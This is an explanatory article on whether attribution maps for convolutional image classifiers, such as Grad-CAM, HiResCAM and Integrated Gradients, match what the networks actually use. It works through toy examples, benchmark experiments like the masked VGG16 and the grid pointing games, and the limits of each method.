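# Do attribution maps match what a convolutional network uses to classify?

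## What an attribution map claims about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a number to each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "truck". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which have millions of numerical weights, and nobody can explain a network's output by reading them. An attribution map (also known as a saliency map) is an attempt to explain the output afterwards. It gives each pixel or region of one image a score that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the number for one class. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture.

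A bright patch over a tumour suggests to a radiologist that the network gave its answer because of the tumour. Whether this is correct depends on what the network computes and on what "because" means, which is less settled than it may seem. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what such maps are for.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer passes filters over them. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The grid of results is that filter's feature map. For instance, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values along vertical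 edges where bright meets dark, and values near zero on a plain wall.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows each filter. It computes max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the kink at zero, a stack of filters would amount to one weighted sum of pixels, and attribution would be easy.

Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the previous layer. Between some layers, pooling shrinks the grid by replacing each block of values, such as a 2×2 block, with its maximum or average. The receptive field of a unit, the part of the image that can affect it, therefore grows with depth. After one 3×3 filter, a unit depends on 3×3 pixels, and after a second, it depends on 5×5. After a 2×2 pooling step and a third 3×3 filter, it depends on 10×10 pixels.

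The grid is coarse by the last layers. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a network in which a late layer has a 14×14 grid. Each cell corresponds to a patch 16 pixels square, so a map drawn from that layer can show where the hand is but not the edge of a finger. Neighbouring receptive fields also overlap, so a cell over the background carries some information about the object beside it. Blacking out the object does not solve this, because the neighbouring cells then register the outline of the mask, as *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out.

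Many networks end by averaging each of the last feature maps to a single number. For each class, the final layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds the results to get the class score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so a class's probability can fall when another class's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

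Training adjusts the weights so that the correct label gets a high probability. Nothing in that objective distinguishes the object from its surroundings.

### Gradients and shares

The score of the class in question is f(x), where x lists the pixel values. The gradient lists the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the score would change if only pixel i changed very slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight updates in training, computes all of these derivatives in one pass from the class score back to the pixels. The gradient therefore takes little computation, and it is a post-hoc method, meaning that a user can apply it to a network trained without regard to it.

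Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that the gradient of a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, is w for every image. A photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty field therefore get the same map. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value fixes this, because the product, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, is large only where the weight and the pixel value are both large. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of the change in the output if the input is set to zero.

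The two quantities measure different things and can rank the same inputs differently. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested in two funds. The investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first fund and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second fund. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

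In a network with ReLUs, gradient times input is only an estimate, and a poor one wherever the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient over a whole series of images. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, an uninformative picture (usually a black one) that stands for absent pixels, and fades in the real image along a straight line:

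$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the image. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral. The attributions satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the class score for the image minus the score for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes in the score along the line add up to the total change.

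Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the pixels or which baseline to use. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) note in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that a black baseline gives a black pixel no credit, however much the network relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Changing the baseline also changes the total to be divided. They got their best results by averaging Integrated Gradients over several random-noise baselines, which ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

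### Removing and restoring pixels

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two ways to check a map without a human judge. The deletion score is the average class probability as a program sets pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest. A low score is better, because the probability drops sharply early on if the map ranks the pixels that matter most to the classifier first. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a high average is better.

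The blur is meant to keep the shape of the restored region from affecting the classification. If pixels are restored on a plain canvas and form an oval, the classifier may well label the image "balloon". For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues kept the constant value, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports that, on 200 images of Bangla signs, the ranking from Grad-CAM (a method that weights late feature maps by their gradients) had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for a random order. Maps from a variant, Grad-CAM++, fit tightly around the fingers and look better, but they did worse. When only the region they marked remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, apparently because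 the network had been using the whole hand. Some of that drop may come from the masking itself, which produces images unlike any in training.

### Four meanings of "drives the decision"

"These pixels drive the decision" can mean that small changes to them alter the score, that removing them lowers it, that keeping them alone preserves it, or that they contribute part of a sum that makes up the score. A toy network with two pixels can distinguish these four meanings. Let the class score be f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the input be (1, 1), with both pixels on. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this function to show that gradients and removal tests can both miss an input that matters.

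Suppose the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and both pixels equal 1. Their sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either pixel leaves the score unchanged and the gradient is zero. Switching off one pixel also leaves the score at 1, so neither pixel matters by the removal test, even though either alone is sufficient for that score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) increases both pixels together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the score is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each pixel is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each pixel gets an attribution of 1/2. These attributions add up to 1, the total change in score, as completeness requires.

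All four answers are correct, so a map of zeros and a map of halves can both accurately describe the same function at the same point.

In the reverse case, the score is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a single ReLU with a bias of −1, and the input is again (1, 1). Setting either pixel to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

| Meaning | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes alter the score | No (gradient 0) | Yes (gradient 1 for each pixel) |
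| Removing one pixel lowers it | No (stays at 1) | Yes (falls to 0) |
| One pixel alone preserves it | Yes | No |
| Share of the sum, by Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Integrated Gradients thus gives identical maps for a network that needs at least one of two pixels and a network that needs both. Gradient times input gives the two networks different maps, but for the network that needs both, it attributes 1 to each pixel, so the attributions add up to 2 although the score rose by only 1.

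A better formula will not solve this problem. Ancona and colleagues considered the requirement that the attributions for any set of pixels add up to the change in the score when the whole set is removed. They proved that none of the five methods they compared, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, meets this requirement for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly. The capped sum shows why one number per pixel is not enough. Removing either pixel alone leaves the score unchanged, so each should get 0, but removing both lowers the score by 1, so their attributions should add up to 1.

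Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, build on a related result by Srinivas and Fleuret. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and in general no map can both satisfy completeness and depend on the image only through the region it falls in. Akhtar and Jalwana try to avoid this conflict by choosing a baseline in the same region as the image, which they look for by requiring nearly the same score. But completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the two scores, so their total is then close to zero.

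Removal and retention have exact definitions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) considers the network's average output when a set of pixels keeps its values and the rest take random ones. The set is sufficient if that average stays within a small tolerance ε of the original output. It is necessary if randomising only that set brings the average output within ε of the average for a wholly random image, which is a stricter condition than lowering the score. A set can easily be sufficient without being necessary, because the pixels outside it may hold enough evidence of their own. Fong and Vedaldi turned the same distinction into two searches, a "deletion game" for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse and a "preservation game" for the smallest region that keeps the score high.

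Pixels that "preserve the decision" can preserve a classifier's label while losing most of its confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNet, and Swin-T, which has a different design. On average, about 4% of the image was enough to recover the original class when the rest was masked, but recovering the original confidence as well took about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet50's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image and 0.04 on the pixels sufficient for the label.

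A sufficient set of pixels can also stop being sufficient when a few more are added. For a photograph that ResNet50 correctly labelled "ladybug", Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was sufficient for that label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

### Agreement with the network and agreement with people

A map is consistent when what it highlights matches what the class score depends on. Many papers call this faithfulness or correctness. Because dependence can have any of the four meanings above, a claim of consistency is incomplete without specifying which one applies.

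A map can correctly show what a network uses and still disagree with a human annotation, such as a box drawn around the object. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, if a network classifies an image as "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road is right, but comparing it with a box around the car will penalise it. Fong and Vedaldi's map for an image of chocolate sauce marked the spoon and not the jar of sauce. This looked like a mistake until they obscured each by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train that network, seems to have more spoons than jars in its "chocolate sauce" pictures.

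Networks rely on backgrounds often enough for this to matter. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks reached 40 to 50% accuracy on nine classes, where guessing gives 11%. Networks trained on ordinary pictures of the same classes needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly.

Convolutional classifiers still respond to the background. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) reports that four convolutional designs classified patches of mostly background above chance on six of eight agricultural datasets. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* reports that some ImageNet classes still activate on the background almost every time when the object is masked. For basketball, one of these classes, the activation tends to fall on players and the court.

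Networks differ in how much they rely on the background, even for the same pictures. When Xiao and colleagues showed networks only the backgrounds, accuracy was 42 to 46% for those trained on the nine classes and 12 to 21% for those trained on the full ImageNet. A map that marks the grass behind a dog might therefore be right about one network and wrong about another, and annotating the dog in the picture can't show whether the map is right.

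Improving a map's agreement with annotations need not improve its consistency either. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart, with and without an extra training term that penalises the Grad-CAM map for failing to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra term, the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. Both score changes are about the size of the spread between test groups, so they show no clear gain or loss in consistency. The dataset also has a known flaw. A classifier can predict the type of tumour from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a map that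 highlights the tumour may not show what the network uses.

### Pathways and restrictions

A network's connections can sometimes show what it depends on when human annotation cannot. A pathway is a chain of connected units through which information from a pixel reaches the class score. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all the pathways from a pixel to the score. Each pathway contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its ReLUs (1 where the ReLU is on, 0 where it is off). Setting a weight to zero blocks every pathway through that connection. If all the pathways from a pixel are blocked, the class score cannot depend on that pixel under any of the four meanings, and a map that gives it credit is wrong.

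A forward restriction limits the information that can reach the class score, so it changes the computation that the map has to explain. A backward restriction limits only the signal that an attribution method sends from the class score back to the pixels, so it changes the map but not how the network classifies.

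## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier in which no pathway leads from the bottom 54 rows of pixels to any class score. A correct attribution map therefore gives those rows no credit. They ran eight attribution methods on this network, and seven gave credit to the bottom of the image.

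All eight methods belong to the class activation mapping (CAM) family. They take a weighted sum of the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. They differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps.

### Three ways to weight a feature map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that average each of the last feature maps before the final layer, a step called global average pooling. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, N the number of locations on the grid, and $w_k$ the weight of feature map k for the class in question. Without the bias, the class score is

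$$s = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M^{\mathrm{CAM}}_{ij}, \qquad M^{\mathrm{CAM}}_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums, so the class score is exactly the average of the CAM map. FA-CNN, a more recent design, also computes its class score by summing a map. Many networks end differently. VGG, for example, ends in several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain, which lowered the accuracy of most of their networks by one or two percentage points.

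Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in a feature map, and the average of these gradients becomes the weight of the whole feature map:

$$\bar g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^{\mathrm{Grad}}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar g_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

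The ReLU removes locations with a negative total, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong mostly to other classes. Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network, but it gives each feature map a single weight, so it cannot represent later layers that use a feature at the top of the image and ignore it at the bottom.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient:

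$$M^{\mathrm{HiRes}}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

This is gradient times input, with feature maps in place of the pixels. Users normally also apply a ReLU to this map before displaying it.

Suppose a network has one feature map with two locations, top and bottom, and both have the value 4. The final layer has a weight of 1 for the top and 0 for the bottom. The class score is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the top. The gradient is (1, 0), so HiResCAM gives (4, 0). Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1/2 and gives (2, 2), which attributes half the score to the bottom. Both maps add up to the class score, so a completeness check would not detect the error. If the bottom value rises to 8, the score stays at 4 but Grad-CAM gives (2, 4), which attributes more to the location that the network does not use than to the one it does.

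Averaging can also hide evidence. If the weights are 1 and −1 and the values are 4 and 1, the score is 3 and HiResCAM gives (4, −1). Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to zero, so its map is blank.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) write in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the averaging assumes a feature is equally relevant everywhere in the image. They consider this defensible when the object fills the frame. With a small lesion in a medical scan, the averaging combines the few locations that matter with a large background.

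### Building the wall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. They removed the last pooling step, so the final feature maps have 14×14 locations instead of 7×7. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for every location. They set the weights from the bottom nine rows of the feature maps to zero and kept them at zero while the network trained on ImageNet.

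The masked network still classifies images reasonably well. Its highest-scoring class was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring for 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because the subjects of ImageNet photographs tend to be centred, which leaves enough evidence in the upper part.

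Nine of 14 rows are 64% of the grid, but the unseen zone is only 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. The reason is that the receptive fields of the five connected rows extend far below them. Each layer of 3×3 filters lets in information from one more row underneath, and each pooling step merges two rows into one. Tracing this backwards from the five connected rows gives the number of rows that can affect the class score at each stage:

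| Going back through | Rows that can affect the score |
|---|---|
| Block 5 (three layers of filters) | 5, growing to 8 of 14 |
| Pooling, then block 4 (three layers) | 16, growing to 19 of 28 |
| Pooling, then block 3 (three layers) | 38, growing to 41 of 56 |
| Pooling, then block 2 (two layers) | 82, growing to 84 of 112 |
| Pooling, then block 1 (two layers) | 168, growing to 170 of 224 |

Pixel rows 1 to 170 can therefore affect the class score, and rows 171 to 224 cannot.

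### Credit behind the wall

For the test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes in ImageNet. Every image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class at the bottom. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another, which leaves a visible seam. To avoid the seam in STACK-GEN, the researchers prompted the image generator DALL·E 3 for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the pictures so that one animal lies mostly in the unseen zone.

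Showing the same class twice makes the test demanding, because a feature map that responds to stripes will respond to both tigers. A method with one weight per feature map then has to highlight both tigers or neither.

The results below give the size of the map in the unseen zone as a percentage of the size of the whole map. "Size" here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values.

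| Method | Weight of a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by the feature map's values | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
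| Opti-CAM | Chosen by optimisation to raise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component of the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each location | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These percentages look worse than ordinary shares would because they are square roots. A uniform map would score 49, since the unseen zone is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. A score of 23 means that the unseen zone holds about 5% of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less credit there than a uniform map would, though the correct amount is zero. On STACK-MIX, its score averaged 22.7 and varied widely between images, with a spread of 13.4.

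Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same fault but do not use gradients, so gradients are not the cause. Ablation-CAM sets a feature map to zero, runs the network again and measures how far the score drops. That drop is correct for the feature map as a whole, but Ablation-CAM then spreads it over every location where the map is active, including those at the bottom of the image, which the network cannot see.

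HiResCAM scores zero because a weight of zero blocks the gradient in the backward pass, just as it blocks the signal in the forward pass. The gradient is therefore zero in the bottom nine rows, whatever values those rows contain.

### Grad-CAM in an untrained network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a much simpler network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single fully connected layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled grid are zero. The filter values and the other weights are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value at any location when V is greater than 20:

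$$\mathbb{E}\big[M^{\mathrm{Grad}}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

The feature maps are h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and m is the patch of pixels under the filter at that location. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half of the image that cannot affect the score.

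In the proof, the weight of each feature map is an average of random numbers with mean zero, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. This makes the weighted sum of the feature maps at any location symmetric around zero. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The same argument applies above and below the wall, so two identical patches, one in each half, have the same expected Grad-CAM value.

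The theorem covers only random initial weights and a single linear layer after the pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend these limits by noting that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training and that most designs since the widely used ResNet family end in one linear layer. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, which removes the difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The evidence that the problem persists after training comes from the VGG experiment, which used one masked network.

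### When HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for networks whose last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is a bias plus a weighted sum over all feature maps and locations:

$$s = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is the weight $w^k_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM map is $M^{\mathrm{HiRes}}_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, which is the term that location (i, j) adds to the score. The whole map sums to s − b, and setting the features at one location to zero changes the score by exactly the map's value there. The ReLU applied for display removes the negative terms, so the displayed map no longer has this sum. Grad-CAM replaces each $w^k_{ij}$ with an average over the grid, which the network does not use to compute the score.

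To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling and trained them on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the terms of the class score ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM the distance was zero, as the proof guarantees, so the experiment only tests Grad-CAM.

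Draelos and Carin do not claim a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. The ReLUs between those layers bring back the problems of gradients. For example, if the later layers compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) from two locations that both have the value 1, the gradient is zero and HiResCAM credits neither location. In the masked VGG, HiResCAM is right about the bottom nine rows, but its values for the top five are therefore estimates.

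CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM highlight the same regions when a network uses global average pooling before its final layer. Every location in feature map k then has the same gradient, $w_k/N$, so Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both produce the CAM map divided by N, and the factor disappears when software rescales the map for display. This applies to ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet in their standard forms. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet using networks that included ResNets. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had the same overlap with the annotated objects to two decimal places and almost identical scores on a pixel-removal test.

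The two methods' maps match only for the grid that enters the pooling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which also pool before the final layer, but they took their maps from the last convolution's output before the activation function. The slope of that function varies from place to place, so the gradients vary too, and the two methods gave different maps.

### From the last grid to the pixels

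The proof is about locations on the last grid, but the user sees a heatmap of the whole image. All three methods usually produce this heatmap by bilinear upsampling, which places each grid value at the centre of its cell and blends neighbouring values to fill in the pixels between centres. Zhou and colleagues assumed that this enlargement identifies the relevant parts of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that nothing guarantees such a direct match between cells and pixels.

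In the masked VGG, HiResCAM's enlarged map is always zero from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although the network cannot see only 24%. The pixels in rows 89 to 170 can affect the class score, but HiResCAM can never mark them. If the network recognised a heron by its legs at row 150, the credit would have to appear in the top 88 rows. The score of 0.0 on the stacked images does not reflect this, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured only false credit in the unseen zone, not missing credit elsewhere.

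Many of the pixels in that strip may have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence within a receptive field approaches a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in deep networks, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. Row 90 probably matters much more than row 170. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore proposes spreading each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian of the measured width. This would assign some credit to the strip, but because a Gaussian never reaches zero, it would also assign a little to the unseen zone unless a cut-off were applied.

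The measured width is an average over many images, and in any single image a cell may depend on quite different pixels. Zhang and Günther tested this by changing an image in small steps until the activation in a chosen cell approached zero, then recording which pixels had changed most. For a photograph of a bear, some cells in the last 7×7 grid of a ResNet101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on large parts of the body and the background. In the deeper of their face recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

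Their procedure comes from research on fooling networks, so it finds the pixels that can most easily change a cell's value, which are not necessarily the ones that produced it. The published example images are enough to refute the assumption that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it, but they do not show how wrong a typical heatmap is.

The size of the cells sets another limit. In the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of the last layer's 8×8 grid. The map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans with Grad-CAM and 5.7% with HiResCAM. The researchers' own method reached 7.3% on the same grid and 27.7% when they added a map from an earlier layer with a 30×30 grid.

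### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm at the final layer of networks that end in global average pooling, which include many of the networks people use it on. Grad-CAM also passes randomisation tests, which check that a map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for plant diseases, reports that its Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after such a replacement and no longer corresponded to the leaf. A map that only traced the edges in the picture would not have changed. But passing the test does not show that a map marks the right pixels, since it can depend on the weights and still mark pixels that the network cannot use.

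Selvaraju and colleagues checked consistency more directly. They covered 2,510 photographs one patch at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that filters the gradient. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak.

Grad-CAM's smoother maps often cover objects well. Draelos and Carin, who advise against using it for explanation, found that its maps overlapped with the outlined objects slightly more than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet). They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid raters, who for most classes more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Classifiers tend to rely on small, distinctive parts of an object, so a method that spreads the credit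 too widely can cover more of it. The extra coverage is useful for outlining objects without hand-drawn annotations, but it isn't evidence of consistency.

The advantage also depends on the size of the object. In the PASCAL VOC photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the objects fill 44% of the image on average, and Grad-CAM had an overlap of 37.8% compared with 34.8% for HiResCAM. On the brain scans, HiResCAM had the higher overlap, at 14.4% compared with 11.8% for Grad-CAM.

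Their own method shows again that better localisation can come with worse consistency. It keeps only the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradient. On a single layer, its maps were more concentrated on the tumours than HiResCAM's, but HiResCAM, which keeps the full gradient, reproduces the effect of small changes in the features more accurately.

Grad-CAM maps are rough, and no proof shows that they match what a VGG16 uses to classify, but they can still reveal a real fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Guided by the maps, they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

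The same roughness can mislead in other cases. In examples from Draelos and Carin, a network had detected lung abnormalities in chest scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who had only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network, thinking it relied on the wrong organ.

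## Image grids with disconnected classifier heads

In the masked VGG, the pixels that cannot affect the class score are always at the bottom of the image, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to train the network with the mask in place. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, test existing networks without retraining them. They arrange four photographs in a grid and give each its own classification head (the layers that turn the last feature maps into class scores). The score from a head connected only to the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so a map that assigns importance to them is wrong. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), by the same researchers, adds deeper networks and another method.

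### Three ways to wire a grid

The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle and Schiele introduced with Mario Fritz in 2021, uses an ordinary network. The convolutional layers process the four photographs as one large image, the head slides over the feature maps, and the network averages the head's outputs into one score per class. The photographs show four different classes, and the network must classify each photograph with at least 99% confidence when it is presented alone. A map for the top-left class should then put its credit in the top-left cell, provided the other cells hold little evidence for that class.

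This assumption can fail. One grid had two kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each correctly on its own, but the dogs share low-level features, and the lower dog affected the score for the upper dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore accurately reflect what the network used. GridPG does not block any pathway, so a low result can come from a bad map or from a network that really uses another cell.

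DiFull ("fully disconnected") removes this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own head. This is equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap a neighbouring photograph. Blanking out the other photographs would guarantee less, because the shape and position of a blank patch can still affect the score.

DiPart ("partially disconnected") keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so pixels just across a cell's border can affect its score through overlapping receptive fields.

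| Set-up | Convolutional layers process | The head takes features from | Pixels that cannot affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | The whole grid | All four cells | None |
| DiFull | Each photograph separately | One cell | Everything in the other three cells |
| DiPart | The whole grid | One cell | Those outside the receptive fields of that cell's features |

In a very deep network, the theoretical receptive field may cover the entire grid. DiPart then cannot rule out any part of the grid as an influence with certainty, and it relies on distant pixels having little influence in practice.

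### The localisation score

All three set-ups use the same score. Let $P_i$ be the sum of the positive attributions in cell i, with negative ones left out. The score for cell i of an n × n grid is that cell's share of the total over all n² cells:

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

In a four-cell grid, a map confined to the correct cell scores 1 and a uniform map scores 1/4. Rao and colleagues give a map with no positive attribution a score of 0. *DAVE* (2026), which applies GridPG to vision transformers, excludes such maps, so averages from the two works are not strictly comparable.

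Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each set-up. For GridPG, they tested all four cells of 500 grids. For DiFull and DiPart, they put two photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners of each of 1,000 grids and tested only those corners. The repeated class has the same purpose as the doubled animals in the masked VGG.

The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, and the extension brought the total to seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For the middle and last layers, they treated everything before the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and divided the credit among that layer's values instead of the pixels.

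### Results by method and layer

At the input, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did poorly on GridPG. Their positive credit was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. On DiFull they were almost perfect at every layer, because no gradient reaches the disconnected cells. They fell slightly short of perfect because enlarging coarse maps blurs credit across cell borders.

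A very noisy map can still get a near-perfect DiFull score, because even credit scattered at random within the right cell would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore call good localisation on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

Most of the CAM methods did worse on DiFull than on GridPG at the last layer. They use one weight per feature map, so they assigned attribution to both photographs of the repeated class. Layer-CAM, which weights each location separately, did not do this. At the input, the other CAM methods marked edges in all four cells, and their median GridPG score was below that of a uniform map.

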